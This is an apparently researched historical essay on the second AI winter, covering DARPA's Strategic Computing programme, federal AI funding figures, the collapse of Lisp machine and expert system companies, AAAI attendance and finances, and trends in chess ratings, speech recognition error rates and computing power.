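The self-driving vehicle worked better than its cancellation suggests. Martin Marietta, a defence company, built it for a little over $13 million. In its formal test in November 1987, it averaged 14 kilometres an hour on a road, 4 more than DARPA required, and steered around plastic dustbins. At a review panel the next day, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the engineers but said the project was "too much demo-driven", because they spent their time looking for existing techniques to get them through the next demonstration.

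DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and formally cancelled the vehicle in April 1988. The Army, its intended user, had never shown much interest in it. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target. In 1984, Drew McDermott had described a worst case in which the programme collapsed because its vehicles failed to move, but DARPA cancelled this vehicle even though it could drive. Carnegie Mellon continued to develop its own vehicles, and the Defense Department started new driverless vehicle programmes in the early 1990s.

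The pilot's assistant never reached a working cockpit. In a March 1988 simulation, it took 180 minutes to do the computing for a 30-minute flight. This was on schedule, since DARPA expected faster computers to close the gap, but the project ended in the early 1990s without a finished system. The naval planning system was in regular use at Pacific Fleet headquarters by 1987. It took 90 minutes to do work that had taken the staff 15 hours.

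### Britain and Japan

Fear of Japanese competition helped raise much of this money. The Japanese government launched its Fifth Generation project in 1981, aiming to make AI a reality by 1992. Feigenbaum co-wrote a book warning that Japan would overtake the United States, and called for a national programme comparable to the space shuttle. He stood to gain from such spending, as two companies he had co-founded, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, won the Strategic Computing contracts to develop general-purpose tools for building expert systems.

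Roland and Shiman conclude that the Fifth Generation project strengthened Japanese computing, but that the American lead in AI and software grew over the decade. Phillips lists other writers' explanations for why Japan did not overtake the United States, including expectations that were too high, the difficulty of setting up a new kind of laboratory in Japan, and a lack of enthusiasm among researchers.

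Britain responded to Japan's Fifth Generation project in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which government and industry funded jointly. Alvey covered chips and software engineering as well as expert systems and speech technology, so its budget would overstate British spending on AI. Both programmes are a poor basis for an annual series of AI funding, and neither can show whether public money for AI fell in its country after 1987.

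### Did federal AI funding collapse?

The best American figures are in the National Academies' study and cover 1984 to 1988. They are in current dollars, so inflation accounts for a little of the growth.

| Federal funding ($ million) | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic AI research | 44.1 | 63.1 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 86 |
| All AI research, without Strategic Computing | 56.6 | 94.1 | 136 | 165 | 159 |
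| All AI research, with Strategic Computing | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |

The two totals differ by $116 million in 1986 and $115 million in 1988. These differences match figures for the whole Strategic Computing budget in those years, so the higher total appears to count all of the programme as AI, including chips and parallel computers. The lower total leaves out even the programme's work on expert systems and computer vision. True spending on AI must lie between the two. By either measure, it more than doubled in four years. In 1988, when the Lisp machine market was already in serious trouble, the lower total fell by 4 per cent and the higher one rose by 7 per cent.

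In 1988, DARPA cut its spending on basic AI research from $44 million to $36 million, but civilian agencies raised theirs from $26.5 million to $35 million, so total federal spending did not fall. An AI researcher who depended on DARPA could still reasonably remember 1988 as the start of a winter.

There is no clean series for total federal AI funding from 1989 to 2000. The National Academies give only scattered figures for DARPA. Its information sciences budget, which paid for basic AI research along with work on software and microelectronics, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, a drop of 37 per cent before adjusting for inflation. But in 1995 DARPA spent about $60 million on an applied programme called Intelligent Systems and Software, only part of which was AI. Without figures for other years, nobody can tell whether growth in applied work made up for the loss in basic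 research.

Public funding for AI in the United States had not collapsed by 1988. A collapse in the 1990s is plausible for DARPA's basic research but unproven for the government as a whole.

The evidence is clearer that AI lost ground to other kinds of computing. For fiscal 1992 the White House requested $638 million across several agencies for high-performance computing, including very fast computers, networks and problems such as modelling the weather. This was $149 million more than the year before, and the increase alone was more than half of the highest estimate of all federal AI funding in 1988. Figures for federal support of computing research as a whole would show growth in these years, while AI researchers at DARPA were defending their budgets.

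### What caused the bust

Cuts to public AI research can't have started the commercial bust, though they may have deepened it. Symbolics' product sales began to fall in fiscal 1987 and LMI went bankrupt that April, months before Schwartz arrived at DARPA and while federal AI funding was still growing. The bust more likely contributed to the cuts, since Roland and Shiman think the failures of AI companies helped turn opinion against the field.

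The Strategic Defense Initiative's office gave DARPA's computing programme $15.2 million in fiscal 1987 and, by Roland and Shiman's account, more in each year up to 1992. Graylin and colleagues connect part of Symbolics' decline with the end of the initiative, which had paid for many expert system projects, but these dates don't fit that explanation. The initiative may, however, have bought fewer Lisp machines.

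Cheap general-purpose computers are the best explanation for the hardware bust. Companies such as Sun Microsystems sold workstations that could run Lisp and other software. A Symbolics machine was the better tool for AI programmers, according to Phillips, but it cost about twice as much. Sun and the large chip makers could also spread their development costs over many more customers, so they improved their products faster.

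Graylin and colleagues put more blame on Symbolics' managers. The company had no agreed goal and tried to make everything itself, from chips to email software. It also signed ten-year office leases shortly before sales fell. These mistakes surely made matters worse, but they don't explain why LMI, Xerox and Texas Instruments also abandoned Lisp machines, since all three had different managers and two had far more money. Knight thought Symbolics would probably have struggled even under good management.

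Many expert system projects disappointed customers, mainly because the rules were brittle and needed constant upkeep. John McCarthy argued that a small change in knowledge or practice could make a set of rules obsolete. A company that changed its products often, as DEC did, had to keep revising its rules. Phillips found that many companies built a prototype and never put it into regular use. Cheap workstations don't explain these problems, and if anything, cheaper hardware should have helped the software companies.

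Customers could have known during the boom that expert systems were brittle. In 1985 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment called them the first real commercial products of AI research, but said that only "fundamental breakthroughs" would overcome their weaknesses. Brittleness therefore better explains why the boom could not last than why it ended when it did. The end probably took a few years to come because buyers needed that time to build a system, try to connect it to their databases, and find out what it cost to maintain.

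DARPA's contracts with Teknowledge and IntelliCorp directly tested whether better tools could solve the problem. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA wanted 30,000 rules, 12,000 applied per second, and a general-purpose tool. Both companies produced useful software, but neither delivered such a tool, and both went back to building systems for one customer at a time. Faster computers would not have solved the problem of organizing knowledge. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work at Teknowledge, wrote in 1992 that there was still no theory of how to do this so that systems could grow without becoming unintelligible.

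Douglas Lenat's Cyc project set out to write down enough common sense that a program would not fail on simple matters outside its speciality. It began in 1984 with industry funding, and Lenat expected it to take ten years. In 1989 the team thought five more years would be enough. By 1999 Cyc belonged to a small private company, and the estimate for a consumer product was about ten more years.

Excessive promises made the fall steeper by bringing in customers who had little use for the technology. In a 1986 study for the accountants Coopers & Lybrand, most financial executives were unenthusiastic about expert systems, but many said they could not risk staying out. Symbolics sold many machines to companies that did not know what to do with them. Such buyers inflated sales in 1985 and 1986 and had no reason to order again, so part of the fall was a return to real demand.

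Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables and came onto the market at about the same time. Relational databases also began as a bold idea that many people thought impractical. Researchers at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, built impressive prototypes, and start-ups with close ties to universities turned the idea into products. Those companies flourished, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world.

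The comparison counts against explanations that apply equally to both industries, such as the inexperience of academic founders, which Phillips ranks high among the causes. Haigh's explanation is that most companies could not develop the skills to use expert systems. They had bought the software to reduce their dependence on experts, but then had to hire scarce and expensive AI specialists to maintain it.

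One comparison can't settle the matter, because the two products also did different jobs. Every large company already kept records of its customers, stock and payments, and its clerks added to them every day. The knowledge for an expert system was mostly in people's heads, so developers had to interview them, and had to start again whenever the business changed.

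## Researchers, conferences and jobs in the 1990s

When the market for expert systems collapsed, many people who had entered the field during the boom stopped attending AI conferences. Most established university researchers seem to have stayed, although they found grants harder to get, and a growing part of the field worked under names other than AI. The number of students and young researchers who gave up AI is much less certain.

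### Who stopped attending

Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999, and had fully recovered by the early 2010s. By this measure the slump lasted about 25 years, compared with six for the second AI winter as conventionally dated.

However, most people at the big conferences of the 1980s were probably not academics. The AAAI put paid attendance at its 1988 national conference at 5,588, which may be a misprint because it is suspiciously high for two years after the peak. Its breakdown by occupation is more useful. Research scientists made up 14 per cent of attendees, and professors, deans and teachers 8 per cent. Engineers, managers, programmers, consultants and similar staff made up about 53 per cent, and the rest did not answer. Researchers and teachers were about 29 per cent of those who answered.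 If they had all kept coming and everyone else had stopped, attendance would have fallen by about 70 per cent. Some of the engineers surely did research too, so attendance could not have fallen quite that far without AI losing researchers.

Companies also came to the conferences to sell things, and in 1988 there were 96 vendors with 1,731 exhibition staff. Bruce Buchanan, who had helped to build DENDRAL, was the society's secretary-treasurer from 1986 to 1992. He recalls in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* (2005) that the expert systems boom raised attendance for long enough to bring the society substantial income. The society's audited accounts show which parts of that income disappeared.

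| AAAI revenue | 1989 | 1992 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership fees | $471,000 | $446,000 | −5% |
| Conference technical programme | $715,000 | $465,000 | −35% |
| Exhibitions | $516,000 | $273,000 | −47% |
| Magazine | $188,000 | $73,000 | −61% |
| Tutorials | $672,000 | $246,000 | −63% |

The three conference figures for 1989 come from the international AI conference, which the AAAI helped to run that year, so they are not strictly comparable with the 1992 figures. The magazine and membership figures don't have this problem and suggest that advertisers left much faster than members. In March 1993 the new treasurer, Norm Nielsen, told the society's council that exhibition revenue had "plummeted" since 1992 because industry had turned to other areas, according to minutes published by the AAAI (1993).

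The AAAI itself was in no financial danger. Its reserves grew from $3.2 million at the start of 1987 to $7.0 million at the end of 1992. But its 1992 surplus of $175,000 depended on about $408,000 from investments. Without that money it would have lost some $230,000, slightly more than the $200,000 it gave away in grants and scholarships. It was now using money saved during the boom to pay for students to attend meetings.

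Membership is harder to follow from year to year. The AAAI had about 13,000 members in 1990, nearly four times as many as SIGART had in 1978, and Nielsen reported in 1993 that the number had been falling for two years. After costs, memberships earned the society $319,000 in 1987 and $306,000 in 1992, although it had raised the annual fee for an individual from $25 to $40. As a rough estimate, the society lost nearly 40 per cent of its members between those years, if costs were the same in both and the average payment rose as much as the individual fee. The true figure was probably lower, because student and library fees rose less.

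A fall in the number of papers submitted is better evidence that research suffered, since people who came to buy or sell software seldom submitted any. ConfIDent's *AAAI 1990* (2023), an entry in a database of academic conferences, lists 892 submissions to that year's AAAI conference and 161 acceptances. ConfIDent's *AAAI 1992* (2023) lists 636 submissions and 133 acceptances, so submissions fell by 29 per cent in two years. The researchers may have given up, or they may have sent their papers to more specialised meetings.

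The AAAI's separate conference on deployed applications shrank even more. Senator counts 30 papers at the first one in 1989 and 16 in 1993. Phil Klahr, who chaired the 1993 programme, blamed the drop in submissions partly on academic procedures that did not suit people in industry. He had more success that year by getting committee members to ask for papers.

### Professors, students and jobs

Haigh writes that he has seen no evidence of AI courses disappearing or of established faculty leaving in large numbers for other areas of computer science. This is a historian's impression rather than a count, but it is what one would expect, since professors with permanent posts can keep working on an unfashionable subject and universities are slow to drop courses.

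The official computer science curriculum gave AI more weight at the worst point of the commercial bust. The ACM's model curriculum treated AI as an advanced elective in 1968 and still made it optional in 1978. A 1988 task force named AI and robotics as one of nine core areas of computer science. The 1991 model curriculum made them one of ten subjects that every student should cover, though with only nine hours of lectures, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM. Committees take years to agree on a curriculum, so these decisions partly reflect the enthusiasm of the mid-1980s. They also only loosely matched what universities taught.

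Haigh's university, Manchester, had four AI faculty in the early 1990s, along with postdocs and funded doctoral students. In 1995 Russell and Norvig published the first edition of their standard AI textbook, which would have had a poor market if AI courses were closing.

Young researchers were more exposed to the downturn than professors. Haigh thinks grants became harder to get once AI was no longer fashionable, and that this reduced opportunities for graduate students and postdocs. The AAAI's records from 1990 are ambiguous. Requests for workshop grants had dropped well below those of earlier years, but so many more students were applying for travel money that the council raised the travel budget from $25,000 to $40,000. There may have been more students in the field, or their supervisors may have had less money to send them to conferences.

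Figures for new doctorates and faculty by speciality would be much better evidence. The Computing Research Association collects them from North American departments in its annual Taulbee Survey. If AI's share of new doctorates fell through the 1990s while the shares of databases and networking rose, AI was losing recruits, even without any professors leaving.

Enrolment data cover only part of the period. The AI Index (2017) found that the number of students taking Stanford's introductory AI course had grown elevenfold since 1996, or about 12 per cent a year on average, but most of that growth may have come during the deep learning boom. The same survey describes steady growth from 2000 in both AI papers and enrolment in Stanford's introductory AI and machine learning courses, while investors took notice only around 2010. So student interest was rising at Stanford while AI was still out of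 fashion elsewhere. Stanford was one of the field's leading centres, and enrolment might have followed quite a different trend at a weaker department.

The AI job market of the boom years is hard to measure, though there are descriptions of it. Haigh writes that in 1984 anyone who could claim a few months of AI experience could find well-paid work, and that a shortage of specialists drove up wages. Senator remembers articles from 1985 and 1986 written on the assumption that qualified AI scientists could choose among sponsors. Companies then closed or renamed many of their AI groups, and people with only a few months' experience presumably went back to ordinary programming. The AI Index's figures on job advertisements start in 2013, too late to show how many AI jobs disappeared. Measuring that would require counting the advertisements in newspapers and trade magazines from about 1982 to 1995.

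AI also took a long time to recover its standing among other computer scientists. No AI researcher won the Turing Award in the sixteen years from 1995 to 2010. The 2011 award went to Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, for methods of reasoning with probabilities, which he had set out in a book in 1988, as the second winter was beginning.

### Work under other names

Books are the clearest evidence that the term "artificial intelligence" fell out of favour. In Google's count of phrases in books, "expert systems" was about as common as "artificial intelligence" at its peak in the late 1980s. Both fell steeply in the 1990s, "expert systems" faster. By 2010, mentions of "artificial intelligence" were below a third of their peak and still falling, although AI's share of computer science papers had risen in both the 1990s and the 2000s and conference attendance had nearly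 recovered. Researchers seem to have returned to the field several years before the term came back into use.

Builders of practical systems also changed their vocabulary. By Senator's counts, up to 53 of the 108 papers at the AAAI's applications conference from 1989 to 1993 had "expert" or "knowledge" in the title, compared with at most 14 of 51 from 1994 to 1996. The yearly numbers are erratic, with "expert" in eight titles in 1991, one in 1992 and five in 1993, and some of the change came from researchers using other techniques. But every paper described a program in use, so people were still applying AI as the old terms became rarer. Senator also lists names that researchers put on proposals to avoid "AI", including "machine intelligence", "decision support" and "optimization".

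Some researchers disliked the name "artificial intelligence" even before the winter. When Buchanan and three colleagues met in 1979 to plan the AAAI, they considered many alternatives because the name was controversial among researchers and inflammatory to some outsiders. They kept it because nobody could suggest a name that most people preferred, and because the initials might give the new association some of the prestige of the AAAS, the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

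Many researchers moved to different conferences. In the 1980s two general meetings, the AAAI's and the international one, dominated the field. By the early 2010s, Haigh writes, AI researchers were spread over about a dozen conferences on subjects such as robots, computer vision and neural networks. Senator gives the example of data mining, the search for useful patterns in large databases. The AAAI began sponsoring an annual conference on it in 1995, and the conference became independent in 1999. Combined attendance at AI conferences was lowest around that time, so the total depends heavily on whether it includes such offshoots.

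The largest of the newer meetings, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then called NIPS), started in the late 1980s and had outgrown the AAAI's conference by the 2010s. It drew over 8,000 people in 2017, according to Synced's *A Statistical Tour of NIPS 2017* (2017). The AI Index's attendance figures show that researchers moved from symbolic reasoning to machine learning and that a smaller community kept working on symbolic methods.

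The recovery is harder to judge because the number of conferences grew. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* reports that six of the seven largest AI conferences had a combined 27,396 attendees in 2018, after average growth of 21 per cent a year since 2011, which implies roughly 7,200 in 2011. Someone who went to four of those conferences in a year is counted four times, whereas an AI researcher in 1986 had only one or two big meetings to attend. Total attendance could therefore return to its old level with considerably fewer people.

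Some researchers at these conferences had never wanted to join AI, so not everyone there was doing AI under another name. When Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference in 2011, invited machine learning specialists onto its programme committee, few were interested. Mackworth (2005) admits in *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI* that the young field had worked hard to exclude pattern recognition, neural networks and even probability theory, but says that it had since become more open. Part of the later growth in "AI" therefore came from counting people the field had once excluded.

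Research on general intelligence may have suffered more than these numbers show. In 1991 the robot builder Rodney Brooks, who later ran MIT's AI laboratory, complained that "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more." He thought researchers had retreated into narrow problems. According to Senator, funders in this period also tended to prefer specific tasks, such as planning or interpreting images, to general approaches. A computer vision researcher who left the AAAI's conference for a specialised one was still doing AI, but fewer people may have been trying to combine vision, language and reasoning in one machine. That decline could matter more than a fall in attendance for forecasts of human-level AI.

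Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, writes that the AAAI's main challenge from 1993 to 1995 was to set out a path for AI that the widest possible range of researchers could support. After the disappointments of the 1980s, the society also had to predict realistically what AI could contribute to technology in the next decade.

### The Semantic Web

The Semantic Web, a large research programme of the 2000s, is missing from most histories of AI. James Hendler, Ora Lassila and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, proposed it in 2001. Web pages would carry labels that programs could interpret, showing, for example, which text on a clinic's page was a doctor's name and which was an opening hour. Programs called software agents would then reason about this information and act for their users, perhaps by making an appointment. The methods came from the branch of AI that represents knowledge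 in logical form, and Hendler had been on the AAAI's council in 1993.

In *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) argue that these technologies were a forgotten wave of AI. They collected 16 illustrations of AI's booms and winters from papers, blogs and presentations, and converted each to a scale on which its highest point was +10 and its lowest −10. Combined, the illustrations show 1995 to 2010 as a winter, and none of them mentions the Semantic Web or software agents as a boom. The scale can't show how deep that winter was, because the lowest point of every illustration becomes −10, whether it was drawn as a slight dip or a complete collapse. The illustrations also aren't independent measurements, since their makers probably learned the story from many of the same histories.

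Searches for "software agents" on Google Scholar, an index of academic writing, give a very different picture of the same years.

| Period | Results for "software agents" |
|---|---|
| 1985–1989 | 39 |
| 1990–1994 | 463 |
| 1995–1999 | 6,320 |
| 2000–2004 | 15,700 |
| 2005–2009 | 16,700 |
| 2010–2014 | 16,300 |
| 2015–2019 | 15,400 |

Google Scholar's better coverage of recent work could hardly explain a fourteenfold rise between the early and late 1990s. The other totals in the study are much less reliable. A search for "software agents" with no limit on dates returned 5.94 million results, about 70 times the combined total for the five-year periods from 1970 to 2024. The undated search probably also caught documents that contain the two words separately. The study's total of 3.41 million results for "Semantic Web" comes from the same kind of search, so it is poor evidence of the field's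 size.

The ACM's classification of computer science puts the Semantic Web under information systems, not AI, though it lists intelligent agents under AI. In a 2024 lecture, Lassila suggested that researchers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because it had a bad reputation, and wrote about agents and knowledge representation instead. This is one participant's memory more than 20 years later, but it fits what happened to the term in books.

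The Semantic Web never became what its founders had described. Programs did not browse the web and make appointments, and most users found the more elaborate logical languages too complicated. Companies adopted some of the simpler ideas, for instance in the databases of linked facts behind search engines. The programme could therefore count as another boom followed by disappointment, in the middle of a period that the drawings show as one long winter. It is good evidence that AI research was active in those years, but not that the research was succeeding.

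### Europe and South Korea

Most of the evidence for the slump comes from the United States, and records from elsewhere are patchy. The European AI conference had 598 attendees in 1994, including 143 students, according to the minutes of the federation of European AI societies (EurAI, 1994). The 1996 conference received 456 papers and accepted 133 (EurAI, 1996). European researchers were still submitting papers in large numbers, but we can't tell from two isolated years whether the numbers had risen or fallen since the 1980s.

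South Korea is the best-known exception to the downturn. Its AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Haigh cites a 2018 article for this, by Y. Shin, on Hangul, the Korean alphabet, and the "spring" of Korean AI research.

The Korean case shows that the winter didn't affect every country, but it doesn't show that AI was doing especially well in South Korea. The country was expanding its research in many fields at the time, so AI funding could have risen every year while its share of research spending fell. Korea also had less to lose, since most of the companies that failed were American. Yearly figures for AI's share of Korean research spending would show whether the country favoured AI or was spending more on everything. The same figures for Japan, France and Germany would show whether South Korea was unusual or the winter was mainly an American and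 British event.

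## Did the technology keep improving? Chess, speech recognition and computing power

Few performance records run long enough to show whether the winters slowed the technology itself. The longest is for chess, and there are useful figures for speech recognition and computer speed. As far as anyone can tell, chess programs and computers improved at about their usual pace through both winters. Speech recognition improved quickly during the second winter, but researchers had no consistent tests of it during the first. None of this shows that machines were getting closer to general intelligence, because nobody was measuring that.

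### Chess ratings

The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A player rated 200 points higher should score about 76 per cent. A beginner is rated about 800, an average club player about 1,500, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882.

Alex Bernstein's program for an IBM mainframe played the first complete computer games in 1957. A common estimate puts it at about 800 points, but AI Impacts could find no source for this (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020). A published graph shows a machine above 1,000 points in about 1950, before any computer could play a full game. The record is more useful from the mid-1960s, when an early version of the program MacHack had about 1,500 points, according to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012). *Algorithmic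 Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the best programs of 1980 had about 2,000. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2,902, more than any human had achieved, and *PAWN* (2026) gives 3,692 for a recent leader, Stockfish 18.

| Period | Rating at start | Rating at end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s to 1980 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 33 |
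| 1980 to 2006 | 2,000 | 2,902 | 35 |
| 2006 to 2026 | 2,902 | 3,692 | 40 |

The ratings come from different lists and computers, so the small differences between the rows mean little. The overall pace agrees with *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which collected ratings for programs from 1957 to 2019 and found an average gain of 37.6 points a year.

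The best chess programs were probably getting noticeably stronger in the middle of the first winter. The chess master David Levy said that until 1977 no program was good enough to be worth a formal match, and that Chess 4.5 then changed his mind. The first row of the table can't confirm this improvement, because it would look the same if programs had reached 2,000 points by 1974 and then stopped improving.

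The evidence for the second winter is better, because the Swedish Chess Computer Association has published ratings since 1984. Grace found fairly smooth progress on its list between 1985 and 2007, at about 50 points a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found only one notable jump between 1984 and 2018, in 2008, when programs made about four years' progress at once. That study looked for sudden leaps, not slowdowns, but it describes the rest of the record as very regular. Ratings on the Swedish list probably rose faster than those in the table above because the list started with home computers. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, its first leader had 1,631 points and ran on a 4 MHz chip, so the early gains include home machines catching up with research machines.

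IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, four years after the conventional end of the second winter. Chess computers' ratings had been rising towards that level for thirty years, though newspapers treated the match as a sudden breakthrough.

### Faster machines or better programs?

A chess program looks ahead through moves and replies, then estimates how good each resulting position is. Lighthill's combinatorial explosion applies here too, since each extra step ahead takes several times more computation than the last. But computers kept getting several times faster, so programs looked further ahead and their ratings rose in a roughly straight line.

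In the 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson tried to isolate the effect of speed by playing versions of his chess program Belle against each other. Each extra level of search added about 200 rating points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and less for stronger ones. Grace cites an estimate that an extra level needs a computer six times as fast. Together, these figures imply a gain of about 260 points for every tenfold increase in speed. Deep Blue's designers assumed 200, and Neil Thompson and colleagues estimate 242 from the historical record.

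Thompson and colleagues also report that computing power explains 88 per cent of the variation in chess ratings, but this doesn't mean that hardware produced 88 per cent of the progress. Ratings, computing power and the quality of programs all rose over the same decades, so comparing ratings with computing power alone attributes some of the programmers' work to hardware. The study also measures computing power as positions examined per second, which goes up when a programmer writes faster code.

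To guard against this problem, Thompson and colleagues compared changes from one program to the next. In that comparison, a tenfold increase in computing power added only 93 points, and computing power explained 3 per cent of the variation. Computing power in chess grew by 38 per cent a year, or tenfold about every seven years. That growth would account for about 34 of the 37.6 points gained per year if each tenfold increase added 242 points, but only 13 if it added 93. Grace's estimate that hardware produced about half of the progress lies between these figures, and she describes the data behind it as very noisy.

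Better programs contributed a lot to the improvement in computer chess. Thompson and colleagues cite a test suggesting that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 personal computer, whereas Deep Blue needed 480 specialised chess processors to reach that level in 1997.

### Speech recognition becomes statistical

In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell advised DARPA that a speech program would need many kinds of knowledge, from acoustics and grammar to the meaning of sentences. Huang, Baker and Reddy recall in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* that people expected this to require breakthroughs in AI. Some researchers, including James Baker at Carnegie Mellon and Fred Jelinek's group at IBM, instead treated speech as a problem in probability.

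Their method used hidden Markov models. A recording of "grey whales" has no gap between the words, and the same vowel sounds different in each because of the sounds around it. A typical system keeps a separate small model for each sound in each context, usually with three states for the sound's beginning, middle and end. A hundred times a second, the computer matches the recording to the most similar of, say, 256 stored sound patterns. Each state has a probability of producing each pattern and a probability of moving on to the next state. Multiplying these gives the probability that a particular series of sounds would have produced the recording. The program then factors in the probability of the words occurring in that order and picks the sentence with the highest combined probability. The computer estimates all these probabilities from recordings and text.

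Word order matters a great deal. *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* reproduces results from 1994 for a task with a 5,000-word vocabulary.

| What the system knew about word order | Words wrong |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.2% |
| How common each word is | 32.8% |
| Which words tend to follow the previous word | 7.4% |
| Which words tend to follow the previous two | 5.1% |

A program can learn all of this by counting words in a large collection of text. IBM got much of its text from 100 million words of legal documents it had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM.

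Work on speech recognition continued through the first winter, but the systems were slow. In the late 1970s the Bakers' program at IBM took about an hour to decode one sentence from a 1,000-word vocabulary, according to the National Academies. By 1984 IBM's system could handle 5,000 words reliably, but a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. The Bakers' company demonstrated a 5,000-word system for continuous speech on personal computers in 1990, and in 1997 it sold one with 23,000 words. Both the method and the computers had improved, and without cheaper computers the method would have had little commercial use.

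### Error rates in the government tests

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. After the dispute over how to judge its 1970s speech programme, DARPA agreed on tests in advance when it returned to speech recognition in 1984. From the late 1980s it ran regular evaluations in which every group used the same recordings.

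Makhoul and Schwartz (1994) report in *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* that the word error rate had fallen more than fivefold in a decade, or about 15 per cent a year. That decade includes the whole second winter. Makhoul and Schwartz worked in the field and wanted to show its progress, but the shared tests limited how much anyone could exaggerate.

The organisers of the DARPA speech recognition benchmarks moved to harder tasks as systems improved, so a single graph of error rates for the whole period would be misleading. *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark* shows that the tasks began with sentences read aloud from a 1,000-word vocabulary, then moved to newspaper text with 5,000 and 20,000 words, spontaneous questions about flights, telephone conversations and news broadcasts. Each change of task pushed the error rate back up, but within a task it usually fell.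 For news broadcasts, for example, *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) gives a lowest error rate of 13.5 per cent, down from 16.2 per cent the year before.

However, DARPA funded speech recognition throughout the second winter, and the Bakers' company won the first of several DARPA contracts in 1986. Progress in speech recognition therefore doesn't show what happens when funding stops. It is evidence that the cuts of the late 1980s did not affect all of AI, and that a well-funded branch could advance quickly while the field's reputation was poor. The 1970s are closer to a test of what happens without DARPA's money, since DARPA had withdrawn and IBM carried on with its own, but there are no comparable error rates from those years.

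### Grace's six domains

Grace looked for other areas in which researchers had recorded performance, and studied six: satisfiability problems (a type of logic puzzle), games (chess and Go), factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning and scheduling, and machine learning. She wanted to know how much of the improvement came from algorithmic progress, meaning better results from the same amount of computing.

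Some of Grace's sources measured this directly. The organisers of a satisfiability contest used the same type of computer in 2007 and 2009, and the time the best programs took on problems that appeared in both years fell by about 13 per cent a year. For games, Grace used experiments to estimate how much of the improvement came from faster hardware and credited the rest to software. She concluded that gains from software were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware, which means that software produced between a third and a half of the total. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the estimate, but with "low confidence".

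Most of her data are too recent to test the winters. The table lists the series that reach back far enough, apart from chess.

| Series | Start and end | Average pace | 1974–1980 | 1987–1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go programs | Early 1980s to 2013 | About one handicap stone a year | No ratings | Rough estimates only |
| Largest number factored | About 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits by about 2010 | 5.5 digits a year | Few records | Growing, partly through much longer computer runs |
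| Accuracy in parsing sentences | 60–77% in 1989 to 93% in 2008 | Very uneven | No tests on real text | 90% by 1992 |

The figures for parsing, which means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, suggest rapid progress in the middle of the second winter. Haigh says statistical parsing entered the mainstream in about 1992. But the parsing figures come from different tests, so some of the rise may come from easier sentences. Factoring isn't usually considered AI.

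Go is more relevant than chess because researchers considered it harder. Programs improved by about one stone a year, where a stone is the unit of advantage that a stronger player gives a weaker one. Progress was uneven. In a contest against young human players, the handicap that programs needed once fell from 17 stones to 13 in a year, and in another period it didn't fall for three years. Individuals, pairs and small university teams wrote most of the programs. Hobbyists working on home computers didn't depend on government grants, which may be one reason why game programs kept improving.

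Later research suggests that Grace's domains improved faster than most, and that rapid progress in software is common but far from universal. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) summarises a 2021 study in which Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson traced more than 100 families of algorithms, covering many standard problems in computing. For problems with a million items, between 30 and 43 per cent of the families improved at least as fast as hardware. The median improvement in speed was 15 per cent a year, according to *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory* (2025). *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) reports that about half of the families barely improved, while 14 per cent improved dramatically. These studies cover exact methods, not the approximate ones that much of AI relies on, which can bring much larger gains.

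### Computers improved regardless

Computer makers had many customers outside AI, so a slump in AI did little to slow them. Thompson and colleagues found that the US weather service increased its computing power by about 50 per cent a year from 1956 to 2017. Steady exponential growth accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in their figures. The service bought a new supercomputer only every few years, so a short pause would not show up in these figures, but they show no sign that growth slowed for the length of either winter.

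Cheaper computing partly protected AI researchers from funding cuts. The number of components on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, and the computing power that a given sum could buy grew at a similar pace. At that rate, a laboratory that lost half of its equipment budget could buy as much computing as before after two years, and 16 times as much after ten. It couldn't replace lost researchers this way, but it could run their old methods on a much larger scale.

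In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), researchers at Epoch AI, a group that collects data on AI systems, estimated how many arithmetic operations were used to train notable systems since the 1950s. This quantity, called training compute, doubled about every 20 months before 2010 (roughly 50 per cent growth a year) and about every six months afterwards (a fourfold increase each year). There are too few early systems to show whether growth slowed during a winter. But the earlier rate is close to the growth rate of the weather service's computers, which suggests that for decades AI developers mostly used whatever the computer industry made affordable. After 2010 they increased training compute much faster than chips were improving, so they must have been using more chips or running them for longer.

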